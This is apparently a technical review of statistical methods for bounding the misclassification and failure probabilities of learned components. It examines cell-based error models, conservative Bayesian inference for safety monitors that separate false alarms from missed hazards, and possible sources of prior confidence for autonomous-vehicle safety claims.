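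Verification is also difficult to scale. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that tools for calculating approximate bounds can handle networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks have millions.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022), Dong, Huang and colleagues tried one such tool, AI2, on four networks, two trained on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. They used a ball around a selected image for each network, and AI2 verified none of the four balls. For the ordinary MNIST network, random sampling gave an estimate of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the share of images in the ball that were misclassified. Under the 2020 argument, that whole ball would count as uncovered, although a random input from it would almost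 never be misclassified.

The sampling figure, however, applies only when nobody is looking for the errors. A reliability estimate for ordinary use is of little help in judging a system that someone is trying to fool. For the same image, an attack program found a misclassified version at a distance of 0.315, just outside the ball's radius of 0.3.

### Adding up small cells

The 2021 model replaces the all-or-nothing test with an estimate of how often the classifier errs in each small region. It divides the input space into *m* cells. For cell *i*, Op*ᵢ* is the probability that the next input falls there, and *λᵢ* is the share of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong. The misclassification probability is the weighted sum

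$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

Both quantities are uncertain, so each has an estimate and a variance. Zhao and colleagues assume that all of them are independent, which lets them multiply the estimates within each cell and add up the variances:

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda]=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i]+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]+\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i]\Big).$$

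The first term comes from uncertainty about how often the cell occurs, and the second from uncertainty about the classifier's error in it. The third is usually small. For example, a cell with a weight of 1% ± 0.2% and an error of 10% ± 3% contributes 0.1% ± 0.037% to the total. If the total roughly follows a normal distribution, its 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

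The main example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square, and each point belongs to one of two classes, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues use cells with sides of 0.004. This gives 62,500 cells (250 × 250), none of which can contain data points with conflicting labels.

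They estimate the weights by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps together. A cell's weight is the resulting density at its centre times its area. To estimate a cell's error, they draw random points from it and count how many the classifier gets wrong, which requires a true label for the cell. A cell with data takes the label of that data, and an empty cell takes the label the classifier gives most often to random points in it. If later data put two labels in one cell, the model sets that cell's error to 100%.

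Zhao and colleagues also tested two synthetic sets of points and, with the changes described below, the two image sets. The equal-weight column gives the plain average error over the cells or, for the image sets, over the cells the model evaluated.

| Data | Error on test set | Equal-weight average | Weighted by profile | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
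| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% | None given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | None given |

In the main example, the weighted figure is higher than the equal-weight one because inputs are most common near the middle of the square, where the two classes meet and the classifier makes most of its mistakes. (The paper's column of variances actually contains standard deviations, since only that reading reproduces its upper bounds.)

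### An upper bound below the test error

In all three examples with points, the upper bound is lower than the error on the test set. This is a bad sign because the model assumes that the data come from the operational profile, which would make the test error an unbiased estimate of the misclassification probability. If the true probability were 0.49%, a test of 1,000 points would produce about five errors, and the chance of 18 or more errors (a rate of at least 1.8%) would be about four in a million.

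The independence assumption makes the bound too narrow, but not by enough to explain the gap. The bumps in the main example have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells get their weights from nearly the same data points. The weights also have to add up to 1, so they can't be independent. Even if every cell's estimate rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be at most 250 times as large (the square root of the number of cells), which would make the upper bound about 0.7%.

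Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks' robustness, since networks trained on such simple data are much more robust than image classifiers. The labelling of empty cells is a more likely cause. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote makes its wrong answer the cell's label, and the recorded error is zero. With two classes, the recorded error in an empty cell can hardly exceed 50%, whatever the real error is. The results fit this explanation, since the test error is almost ten times the estimate with sparse data, which leave more cells empty, but only 1.5 times the estimate with dense data.

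The paper justifies the vote by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. This is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, as the paper acknowledges, and an assessor cares most about those regions. The paper suggests paying people to label them.

The assumption of one true label per cell can fail too. If the true boundary between the two classes is a line across the square, it passes through at least 250 cells. Those cells make up 0.4% of the area, nearly as much as the estimated error. The other assumptions are easier to replace. Developers often collect equal numbers of each class instead of sampling from real use, but an assessor can estimate the weights from unlabelled operational data, which are cheaper to collect. The model also treats inputs within a cell as uniformly distributed, but an assessor who knows more about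 natural variation can substitute another distribution.

### From points to images

The pixel space of images cannot be divided into cells, for the same reason that small balls cannot cover it. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues train a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can roughly reconstruct the image from them. They then estimate the operational profile in this smaller space, which has eight dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.

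Even in eight dimensions, there are about 170 trillion cells if each number ranges from −3 to 3 and the cells have sides of 0.1. The paper examines the 170,000 most probable cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 calculation takes about 43 hours. The paper suggests examining enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the profile and setting the error in the rest to 100%. That would be cautious, but the resulting bound could never be below 1%.

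Dong and colleagues instead place a ball around each image in the data set, pick *k* balls at random and calculate the weighted average

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},$$

where *wᵢ* is the estimated density of the operational profile at ball *i*. The balls are centred on reconstructed images and have a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. To estimate very small errors, the method multiplies a series of larger conditional probabilities. About 18 successive one-in-ten steps, for example, give a figure near 10⁻¹⁸.

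The study compares ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack program has deliberately disturbed.

| Network | Error on test set | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

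At the new estimated error rate of 0.047%, the ordinary MNIST network would make about five errors on the 10,000 test images, but it made 235. The 2021 version of the method gave 3.65% for an MNIST network with the same test error, 77 times the new estimate.

The weights probably explain part of this difference. If the data set represents the operational profile, common kinds of image already appear more often among the balls, so weighting each ball by its density counts their frequency twice. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with an error of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error of 20%. The overall error is 2.9%, but if the easy inputs are also nine times as dense, the weighted average is 1.2%. The weights matter most where the density is very uneven, as Dong and colleagues found for MNIST. A few balls then dominate the average, and the paper's variance formula understates the uncertainty because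 it divides by *k* − 1 as if all the balls counted equally.

For ordinary photographs, the CIFAR-10 estimates err in the other direction. In a random image from a ball of radius 0.1, each colour value differs from the centre image's by an average of 5% of the full range, independently of its neighbours. These differences look like static, whereas real photographs differ in lighting, viewpoint and background. Adversarial training nearly doubled the error on clean test images but cut the estimate by more than two thirds, so which network is more reliable depends on whether the images in actual use contain that kind of noise.

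### Two robots and a hospital tool

Dong and colleagues used their estimate in a safety argument for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, shows how misclassifying an object can lead the vehicle to come too close to what it is inspecting. Engineers can work backwards from an acceptable accident risk to the highest misclassification probability the classifier can have.

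The vehicle's detector recognises six kinds of object, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage. An auto-encoder compresses each image from 196,608 values to eight, and the balls have a radius of 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1, from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images, but its estimated misclassification probability also fell.

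The result was different for a physical wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut the score from 0.988 to 0.801, and the score for one-way signs from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude from the reliability estimates that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

They also applied the method to CORONET, an 11-input decision tree that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. This supports the calculation for a small model, but it doesn't test the steps that images require, such as compression and the choice of ball size.

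### Using the estimate as a prior belief

Zhao and colleagues present the cell model as a way to form the prior knowledge that their earlier work on road testing assumed. The full argument then mixes different kinds of results.

| Step | Kind of result |
|---|---|
| Count every input outside the verified balls as an error | Worst case, if the tool, labels and profile are right |
| Choose the prior confidence *θ* | Judgement |
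| Estimate each cell's error and weight | Ordinary statistical estimate |
| Put an upper bound on the weighted sum | Classical confidence bound, if the model's assumptions hold |
| Update the prior belief with failure-free operation | Worst-case posterior confidence |

The last step is conservative only about what the assessor did not specify. It accepts her values of *ε* and *θ* as given. If she read the main example's upper bound as 97.5% prior confidence that the classifier errs on at most 0.49% of inputs, the formula would give her 95% confidence in a bound of 1% without any operational testing, even though the classifier's error on the test set is 1.8%.

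In this case, the mistake would soon show up in operation, because a classifier with that error rate makes its first error after about 56 inputs on average. If the goal were an error rate of one in a million, a prior too optimistic by the same factor could go undetected for hundreds of thousands of inputs.

To be safe, the assessor has to subtract her doubt about the model's assumptions from the 97.5%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that some assumption fails badly enough to invalidate the bound, she can keep at least 87.5%, however much the doubts overlap. She also needs fresh data for the last step, because using the same inputs to form the prior and to update it would count them twice.

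### Estimating error from operational data

Recent work relies more on direct testing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes tests for finding faults from tests for estimating how often a system will fail in use. Benchmarks are often closer to fault-finding tests because they favour difficult tasks.

Testers can combine the two aims by choosing inputs that are likely to cause errors and weighting the results by how common such inputs are. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests models that work with computer code and compares ways of choosing 200 inputs for experts to label. It scores each method by how close its accuracy estimate is to the model's accuracy on the full set.

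Such methods can give good estimates without giving strong bounds. Suppose 1% of inputs look difficult, and the classifier gets 20% of those wrong and 0.01% of the rest. Its overall error is about 0.21%. Suppose a tester labels 100 inputs from each group. The tester would find about 20 errors among the difficult inputs and could estimate that they contribute 0.20% ± 0.04% (one standard error) to the overall error. The tester would probably find no errors among the easy-looking inputs, but that shows with 95% confidence only that their error rate is below about 3%. Confident mistakes on these inputs could therefore still make up most of the total error.

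The operational profile needs a bound as well. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates it from a usage log for a system of several language models, using the imprecise Dirichlet model. Instead of choosing one prior for the weights, this model considers a whole family of them. In its standard form, if *m_k* of *M* logged inputs belong to category *k*, the expected weight of that category lies between

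$$\frac{m_k}{M+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m_k+s}{M+s},$$

where *s* sets how strongly the priors count and is often 2. For a log with 10 night images out of 100, the range is 9.8% to 11.8%. A classifier that errs on 0.1% of day images and 5% of night images would then have an overall error between 0.58% and 0.68%.

This range reflects ignorance about the prior but not chance variation in the log, which is larger here. A classical 95% interval for the share of night images runs from about 5% to 18%. The model is more useful for categories missing from the log. A category with no entries among 100 could still have an expected weight of up to 2%, so a cautious assessor would add up to two percentage points for errors in that category.

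Herd and colleagues define their cells by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, rather than by pixels. This keeps the number of cells manageable, but a rainy evening contains objects of every class, so no single label applies to the whole cell and someone has to judge whether each answer is correct.

Those judgements can be wrong too. Zhao points out that the reference labels for classifiers may contain errors, and Salako and Muhammad leave label uncertainty out of their 2026 analysis of operational logs. If reviewers miss half of a classifier's errors at random, the assessor in the earlier example needs 166 apparently correct answers instead of 83. If she can't rule out that reviewers miss every error of the kind she is worried about, no number of apparently correct answers is enough.

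## Does it matter which kinds of error a classifier has made?

The calculations for classifiers have so far treated all wrong answers alike. But a safety monitor that allows or stops planned manoeuvres can either raise a false alarm, stopping a safe manoeuvre, or miss a hazard, allowing an unsafe one. In their 2026 work on operational data, Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor may need to know how many errors of each kind occurred, even if her claim concerns only the total. If she omits these counts, conservative Bayesian inference can give her too much confidence.

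### What the total hides

The two kinds of error usually cause different losses. Suppose a missed hazard causes ten times the loss of a false alarm. A monitor that misses one hazard in every 1,000 decisions and raises no false alarms then has the same expected loss as one that raises ten false alarms in every 1,000 and misses nothing. The first is right 99.9% of the time and the second 99%. In *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, Salako (2020) proves more generally that, among classifiers with the same expected loss, the most reliable are those whose failures cause the largest losses.

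A useless monitor can also have a low total error. If one decision in 10,000 involves a hazard, a monitor that allows everything is wrong about only that one.

Salako also applied conservative Bayesian inference to such classifiers, using an unusual partial belief, the probability an assessor gives, before testing, to the exact record she later observes. Suppose she gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a particular sequence of 99 right answers and one wrong one. If she then observes it, her worst-case expected error probability is about 3.5%, and the expected loss is highest if every error is a missed hazard. Few assessors could supply that probability without knowing the record. The 2026 work instead uses the usual belief about an engineering goal.

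### Judging each decision

Counting the monitor's errors requires first establishing what it should have done each time. Salako and Muhammad propose deciding this with a rule that is fixed in advance and applied independently of the monitor's output. Under this rule, the monitor should have stopped the manoeuvre if continuing would have broken a stated safety condition, and should have allowed it otherwise.

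When the monitor allows a manoeuvre, later events usually show whether that decision was correct. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a monitor that detects harmful errors in a car's predictions of how other road users will move. They could check the monitor by comparing those predictions with where the road users actually went.

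When the monitor brakes the car, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so the analyst has to reconstruct the drive without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar reconstruction for drives in which a test driver took over. Engineers simulate the driving software from the moment of the takeover and check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else. If it does, they also simulate the other person's reaction, because a driver behind, for example, might have slowed if the car had slowed. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but there were still 29 simulated contacts in the 6.1 million miles driven with test drivers in 2019. Each reaction model gives a single response, although real drivers vary, and Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but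 not definitive".

In a simulator, the analyst can observe what happens both with and without a safety monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, recorded simulated drives without a monitor and then replayed them with one. They counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as a false alarm, because the car could have braked later and still avoided the crash. With a longer cut-off, some of those false alarms would have counted as correct warnings.

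Salako and Muhammad illustrate the result with an invented log, from which these four decisions come:

| Distance to object | Closing speed | Monitor's decision | Right decision | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 m | 7.4 m/s | Allow | Allow | Later events | Correct |
| 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | Stop | Stop | Reconstruction | Correct |
| 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | Stop | Allow | Reconstruction | False alarm |
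| 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | Allow | Stop | Later events | Missed hazard |

In the second and third rows, the car would reach the object in about 3.1 seconds, yet one stop counts as correct and the other as a false alarm. This difference comes either from details outside the table or from the reconstruction.

### Four cases

*P* is the probability that a decision is a false alarm, and *Q* is the probability that it is a missed hazard. The misclassification probability is *P* + *Q*. The assessor has prior confidence *θ* that this total meets the goal *ε* and wants to show that it is no higher than the claimed bound *p*.

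The log may record the type of each error or only the number of errors, and the assessor may set a lower bound *p*_l on the total alone or on *P* and *Q* separately. Each of the four resulting cases has its own theorem.

For *n* decisions with *k*₁ false alarms and *k*₂ missed hazards, the likelihood is

$$P^{k_1}Q^{k_2}(1-P-Q)^{n-k_1-k_2}$$

if the log records the types, and

$$(P+Q)^{k}(1-P-Q)^{n-k}$$

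if it records only the total, *k*.

The worst-case prior follows the same rule as for a car, but each of its two points is now a pair of values for *P* and *Q*. The pair that meets the goal makes the record as unlikely as possible, and the pair that breaks the bound makes the record as likely as possible. In *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extend their earlier one-point-per-interval result to any number of unknown quantities.

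With no errors, both likelihoods reduce to (1 − *P* − *Q*)ⁿ, which depends on *P* and *Q* only through their sum, so all four cases require the same number of decisions. Salako and Muhammad reuse the numbers from the fatality example as error probabilities per decision, with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. An assessor with 90% prior confidence again needs 69 million correct decisions to be 95% sure of a bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

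### After one error

Suppose the monitor then raises one false alarm. If the log doesn't record which kind of error it was, the calculation is the same as for a car after one fatal crash, and the assessor can regain her confidence.

If the log records the type of each error and only the total has a floor, the false alarm permanently reduces her confidence to zero. Her belief allows a monitor that meets the goal and whose errors are all missed hazards. The worst prior puts all of *θ* on that monitor, which the false alarm rules out. A missed hazard has the same effect, since her belief also allows a monitor that never misses one.

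A floor under each type prevents this. The worst monitor that meets the goal now has a false-alarm probability at the floor, and missed hazards make up the rest of *ε*. The odds on the claim are

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\approx\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\cdot\frac{p_l}{p}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n}.$$

To restore the bound that she could claim before the error, the monitor has to make about

$$n_2\approx\frac{\ln(p/p_l)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

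further correct decisions. The next table compares this with the requirement when the assessor ignores the type and sets a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ under the total.

| Correct decisions before the error | Extra decisions, type ignored | Extra decisions, type known, floor under each |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.49 billion | 1.50 billion |
| 762 million | 12.7 billion | 14.2 billion |
| 20 billion | 66 billion | 318 billion |
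| 98 billion | 8.9 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 900 billion | 9.1 billion | 14 trillion |

Salako and Muhammad give the last figure as roughly 10 trillion, three orders of magnitude above the figure from the analysis that ignores error types. For the looser bound in the first row, the error type makes a difference of only about 1%. The difference grows as the claimed bound approaches the goal.

When the assessor ignores error types, no single monitor that meets the goal can make both the error and the long run of correct decisions unlikely. A nearly perfect monitor would hardly ever make the error but would easily produce the long run, while one that only just meets the goal would be more likely to make the error and less likely to produce the long run. When she separates the types, one monitor can make both unlikely, because its false alarms can be almost impossible while its missed hazards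 are as common as the goal allows. Over a long record, the extra requirement settles at about 15.5 times the number of decisions before the error.

Cars would make this many decisions sooner than they would drive this many miles. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 cars driving day and night would make 900 billion decisions in just under three years. The further 14 trillion would take them about 44 years.

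### How a cautious method becomes optimistic

An analysis that ignores error types does not break the guarantee of conservative Bayesian inference. As in the reply to Popov about road conditions, the guarantee covers only the evidence used in the analysis, and a log that records error types is different evidence.

For any one prior, the confidence based on the error count alone is an average of the confidences for each possible split into false alarms and missed hazards, weighted by the probability of each split given *k* errors. Learning the types can therefore lower the confidence for some splits only if it raises it for others. This need not hold in a worst-case analysis, which can use a different prior for each split. The assessor's belief allows both a prior under which a false alarm severely reduces confidence and one under which a missed hazard does.

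The remedy for an incomplete log follows from this. The assessor calculates the worst-case confidence for every possible split of the error count and takes the lowest:

$$\min_{0\le j\le k}\ \big[\text{worst-case confidence given } j \text{ false alarms and } k-j \text{ missed hazards}\big].$$

With two errors, she checks the cases of two false alarms, two missed hazards, and one of each. If the floors are equal, confidence is lowest when both errors are of the same kind. For the bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, she then needs 3.07 billion decisions in total, slightly more than the 2.91 billion she would need if she ignored error types but kept the same floors. If she has a floor only under the total, the remedy gives zero confidence after any error.

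### Should she look at the types?

Suppose an assessor has a lower bound on the total error rate but not on the rate of each type, and the classifier makes one error. Before she checks the log to see which type it was, she knows that her worst-case confidence will fall to zero whichever type she finds. Statisticians call this dilation, which means that new information widens a range of probabilities whatever it turns out to be.

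Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that it can be sensible to ignore such information. In their example, a doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She learns the patient's address but doesn't know how addresses relate to either disease. Suppose 10% of such patients have tuberculosis. If she allows for every possible relation, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the address. If she ignores the address and assumes flu, she is wrong 10% of the time. If she guards against the worst relation, she chooses at random and is wrong half the time.

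This supports using the error count alone when nobody can recover the types, although Grünwald and Halpern assume that the doctor knows the overall disease rate exactly, while the assessor has only a partial belief about the total error. It is a weak justification for a developer who has the types and leaves them out, because a regulator could reasonably object that the safety claim depends on ignoring information in the log.

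A worst-case confidence of zero is also hard to accept as a judgement of the monitor. Salako and Muhammad's invented log contains 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. Suppose the goal is one error in 10,000 decisions, which the observed error rate beats, and the prior confidence that the monitor meets this goal is 90%. The worst-case confidence that the error rate is within a bound of one in 1,000 is then practically 100% if each type of error has a floor of one in a million on its rate, but zero if only the total error rate has a floor.

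The difference arises because the assessor has not specified how errors divide between the types. If she is sure that neither type is more than ten times as common as the other, a floor under the total is enough, and she doesn't need a separate floor for each type. After one false alarm following 69 million correct decisions, she then needs about 1.7 billion more correct decisions. A limit of 1,000 to one raises this only to about 2.1 billion. She would still need evidence for the limit, since engineers often set a monitor's threshold to make one kind of error much rarer than the other.

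### From a monitor's errors to crashes

The targets in these examples are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from an automotive safety standard or from accident rates. A bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile matches the death rate for human driving. If the same bound applies per decision, a monitor that makes ten decisions a second in a car travelling at 25 miles per hour would make one wrong decision about every 64,000 miles. Decisions a tenth of a second apart are far from independent, so the number of decisions overstates the amount of evidence.

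The theorems assume that the verdict on each decision is correct. If the 50,000 decisions included 200 interventions and the reconstruction misjudged 1% of them, two verdicts would be wrong, as many as there are false alarms in the log. Taking the minimum over splits does not help, because it assumes that the total number of errors is right.

The theorems also give no way to convert an error probability into a crash rate. The conversion depends partly on what the driving system does, as Terrosi and colleagues found when they paired one unchanged monitor with five successive versions of a learned driving system. In heavy simulated traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. The share of crashes that the monitor prevented had fallen from 75% to 60%, because the remaining crashes were harder for it to prevent.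 Terrosi and colleagues tested an immature system and do not expect the figures to carry over to real cars. Their set-up also left out crashes caused by false alarms, such as a collision from behind after needless braking.

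## Where could the prior confidence come from, and why do learned components rarely supply it?

The figure of 69 million miles in the fatality example applies only if the assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the work on road miles explained how to combine such knowledge with test results, but not where to obtain it.

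More driving is an impractical source of prior confidence. A car would need about 21 billion fatality-free miles to give 90% classical confidence in a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 77 times as many as RAND's calculation requires for the human rate. An assessor with that record would not need a prior. The prior confidence has to come from evidence that can support very small failure probabilities without a count of failures, and engineers have some evidence of this kind for conventional software.

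### Programs that may have no faults

A proof about a program covers every input, which no number of tests can do. For a small program, engineers can write down exactly what must never happen, prove that the code prevents it, and then test the result. If all of this succeeds, an assessor may reasonably assign some probability to the program having no dangerous faults.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a program "possibly perfect". A perfect program never causes a critical failure, however long it runs, though it may still break some detailed requirement that has no bearing on safety. They consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified program, but admit that nobody had experience making such assessments. If final testing or analysis finds even one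 fault, the claim no longer holds and the engineers have to replace the whole program.

The idea came from Sizewell B, where the main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Suppose the main system fails on a demand with probability *p*_A, and the backup is imperfect with probability *p*_B. Even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does,

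$$\Pr(\text{both fail on a demand})\le p_A\,p_B.$$

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because perfection is a property of the whole program. Once both are known, a failure of the main system on one demand does not change the probability that the backup contains a fault.

This reasoning does not work for two systems that are both reliable but imperfect. Suppose each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and all the failures come from the hardest 1% of demands, where each system fails a tenth of the time. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. That is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 given by multiplying their overall failure rates. A perfect backup avoids the problem because it handles the hard demands too.

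An assessor must also allow for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a shared misunderstanding of what is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for these. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the main system's probability of failure is 1 in 1,000, and the probability that the backup is imperfect is 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving either system can at most halve that figure.

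The product *p*_A*p*_B is an average over perfect and imperfect backups, so an assessor can't use it directly as the goal in conservative Bayesian inference. She can instead use the probability of perfection from the argument as her prior confidence *θ*. The goal *ε* is then the failure probability that would remain with a perfect backup, which may be zero for a reactor trip. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also consider "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it is practically equivalent to perfection.

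### The record of earlier systems

Developers often support such a claim by pointing out that their earlier products, built in the same way, have never failed. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) turn this argument into a calculation. They treat each product as a random draw from everything the development process might produce, and estimate what share of its products are perfect. A clean record does not prove that a product is perfect, because an imperfect one may have avoided failure by chance.

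In their simplified example, every imperfect product fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the process's products are perfect, and a 10% doubt that at least 99% are. The table shows how failure-free records change the 5% doubt.

| Failure probability of an imperfect product | Earlier products | Clean demands for each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
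| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 million | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 | 1 million | 0.3% |

The assessor needs many earlier products, each with a record long enough to expose its faults. Further demands on a product after that add nothing. She also needs a strong prior belief, and here she starts out 90% confident that the process makes at least 99 in 100 products perfect. Without such a belief, she would need 29 products known to be perfect to have 95% classical confidence that the process succeeds at least nine times in ten.

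In a more general version, imperfect products can have any failure probability. If the assessor specifies too little of her prior, clean records can increase her doubt, in one case from 5% to 5.7%. Under the worst prior, these records come from a process that makes many very reliable products but too few perfect ones. Zhao and colleagues get useful results only when the assessor supplies seven numbers, including a firm limit on how often the process produces an imperfect product that would pass the tests.

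Even for conventional software, the prior confidence rests partly on judgement, but the assessor can base that judgement on a precise specification, a proof and sometimes a family of similar products.

### What a trained network can offer

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any network for a real task is perfect, or even possibly perfect, because machine-learning failures are "too easy to find". A network also has no full specification to prove anything against.

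In their safety framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues tried to save a weaker form of perfection. They divide a network's error into three parts:

- the error that no classifier could avoid, for example because people disagree about the right label for an image
- the extra error of the best network that the chosen architecture allows
- the further error of the network that training actually produced

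An assessor might have some confidence that the last two parts are zero, in which case the goal *ε* is the unavoidable error. The cited support is research on training methods that find a global optimum. But a global optimum is only the best fit to the training data, so the network may still do badly on new data. The unavoidable error may also be far larger than a safety target allows.

Other sources of confidence lead to very different goals. The next table gives the smallest *ε* that each could support with roughly 90% confidence, under favourable assumptions.

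| Evidence | Smallest supported goal |
|---|---|
| 10,000 labelled images with no errors | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per image |
| 10,000 labelled images with 235 errors, as for the ordinary MNIST network | 2.6 × 10⁻² per image |
| Verified balls around 60,000 MNIST images, with a uniform profile | Practically 1 |
| The simplest generalisation bound for a million-weight network and 60,000 images | No goal below 1 |
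| 10 billion simulated miles with no fatality | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per simulated mile |

Test accuracy is the simplest of these. The test images have to come from the operational profile, and developers must not have used them to train or choose the network. Once a network makes errors, testing it on more images only makes the estimate of its error rate more precise. If the rate is 2.35%, more testing will not support a goal of 1 in 1,000.

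Robustness results have the gaps in coverage and labelling described earlier.

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. In the simplest version, an architecture can represent *M* different networks, and the trained one makes no errors on *N* independent examples. With confidence 1 − *δ*, its true error is at most

$$\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

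For a network with a million 32-bit weights, ln *M* is about 22 million. With 60,000 examples the bound is about 370, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Bringing it down to 1% would take 2.2 billion examples. Sharper bounds exist, but without further assumptions about the task they can't do much better than a perfect result on *N* fresh test images, which supports a goal of about 2.3/*N*. The sharper bounds also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, although traffic changes over time.

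Simulation is the only source in the table that comes near the fatality goal. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, though with many versions of the software. Suppose one version completed that many miles without a simulated death, and the assessor treats the 90% confidence level as a probability. If she is also 95% confident that the car is no more dangerous on the road than in the simulator, she can be at least 85% confident that it meets a goal of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the road. She would then need 113 million road miles without a death to show human parity, instead of RAND's 275 million. This result depends on the 95% confidence, which a small sample of road driving cannot support for events as rare as deaths.

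Similar models have shorter records than similar reactors. Zhao and colleagues suggest collecting the histories of networks built in similar ways, and they expect that relying on expert judgement and such past experience will be unavoidable. Suppose a company retrains its network every month and drives 17 million miles with each version. A version that matched the 2013 death rate of human drivers would have an 83% chance of finishing its month without a death, and one 100 times safer would have a 99.8% chance. A month without a death is therefore weak evidence of which kind of version the process produced.

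All this evidence concerns one set of weights in one environment. Salako and Muhammad restrict their 2026 results to the periods between significant software updates or changes of environment, unless the assessor uses a model that allows for such changes. Bensalem and colleagues describe the engineering of learned components as iterative and aimed at continuous improvement, so those periods may be short.

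### Asking an expert

When the evidence is not enough to determine a number, someone has to estimate it. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal elicitation, a structured way of turning an expert's judgement into probabilities. The expert looks at independent test results, robustness analyses, development records and experience with comparable systems, then says how much various possible records of success and failure would surprise her. NUREG-1150, a major nuclear risk study, used formal elicitation for quantities with too little experimental or analytical evidence.

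The question about surprise is a useful check on the fatality example. An expert who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal should give at most an 11% chance to a fatal crash in its first 100 million miles. If she would not bet at eight to one against such a crash, she is not 90% confident that the car meets the goal.

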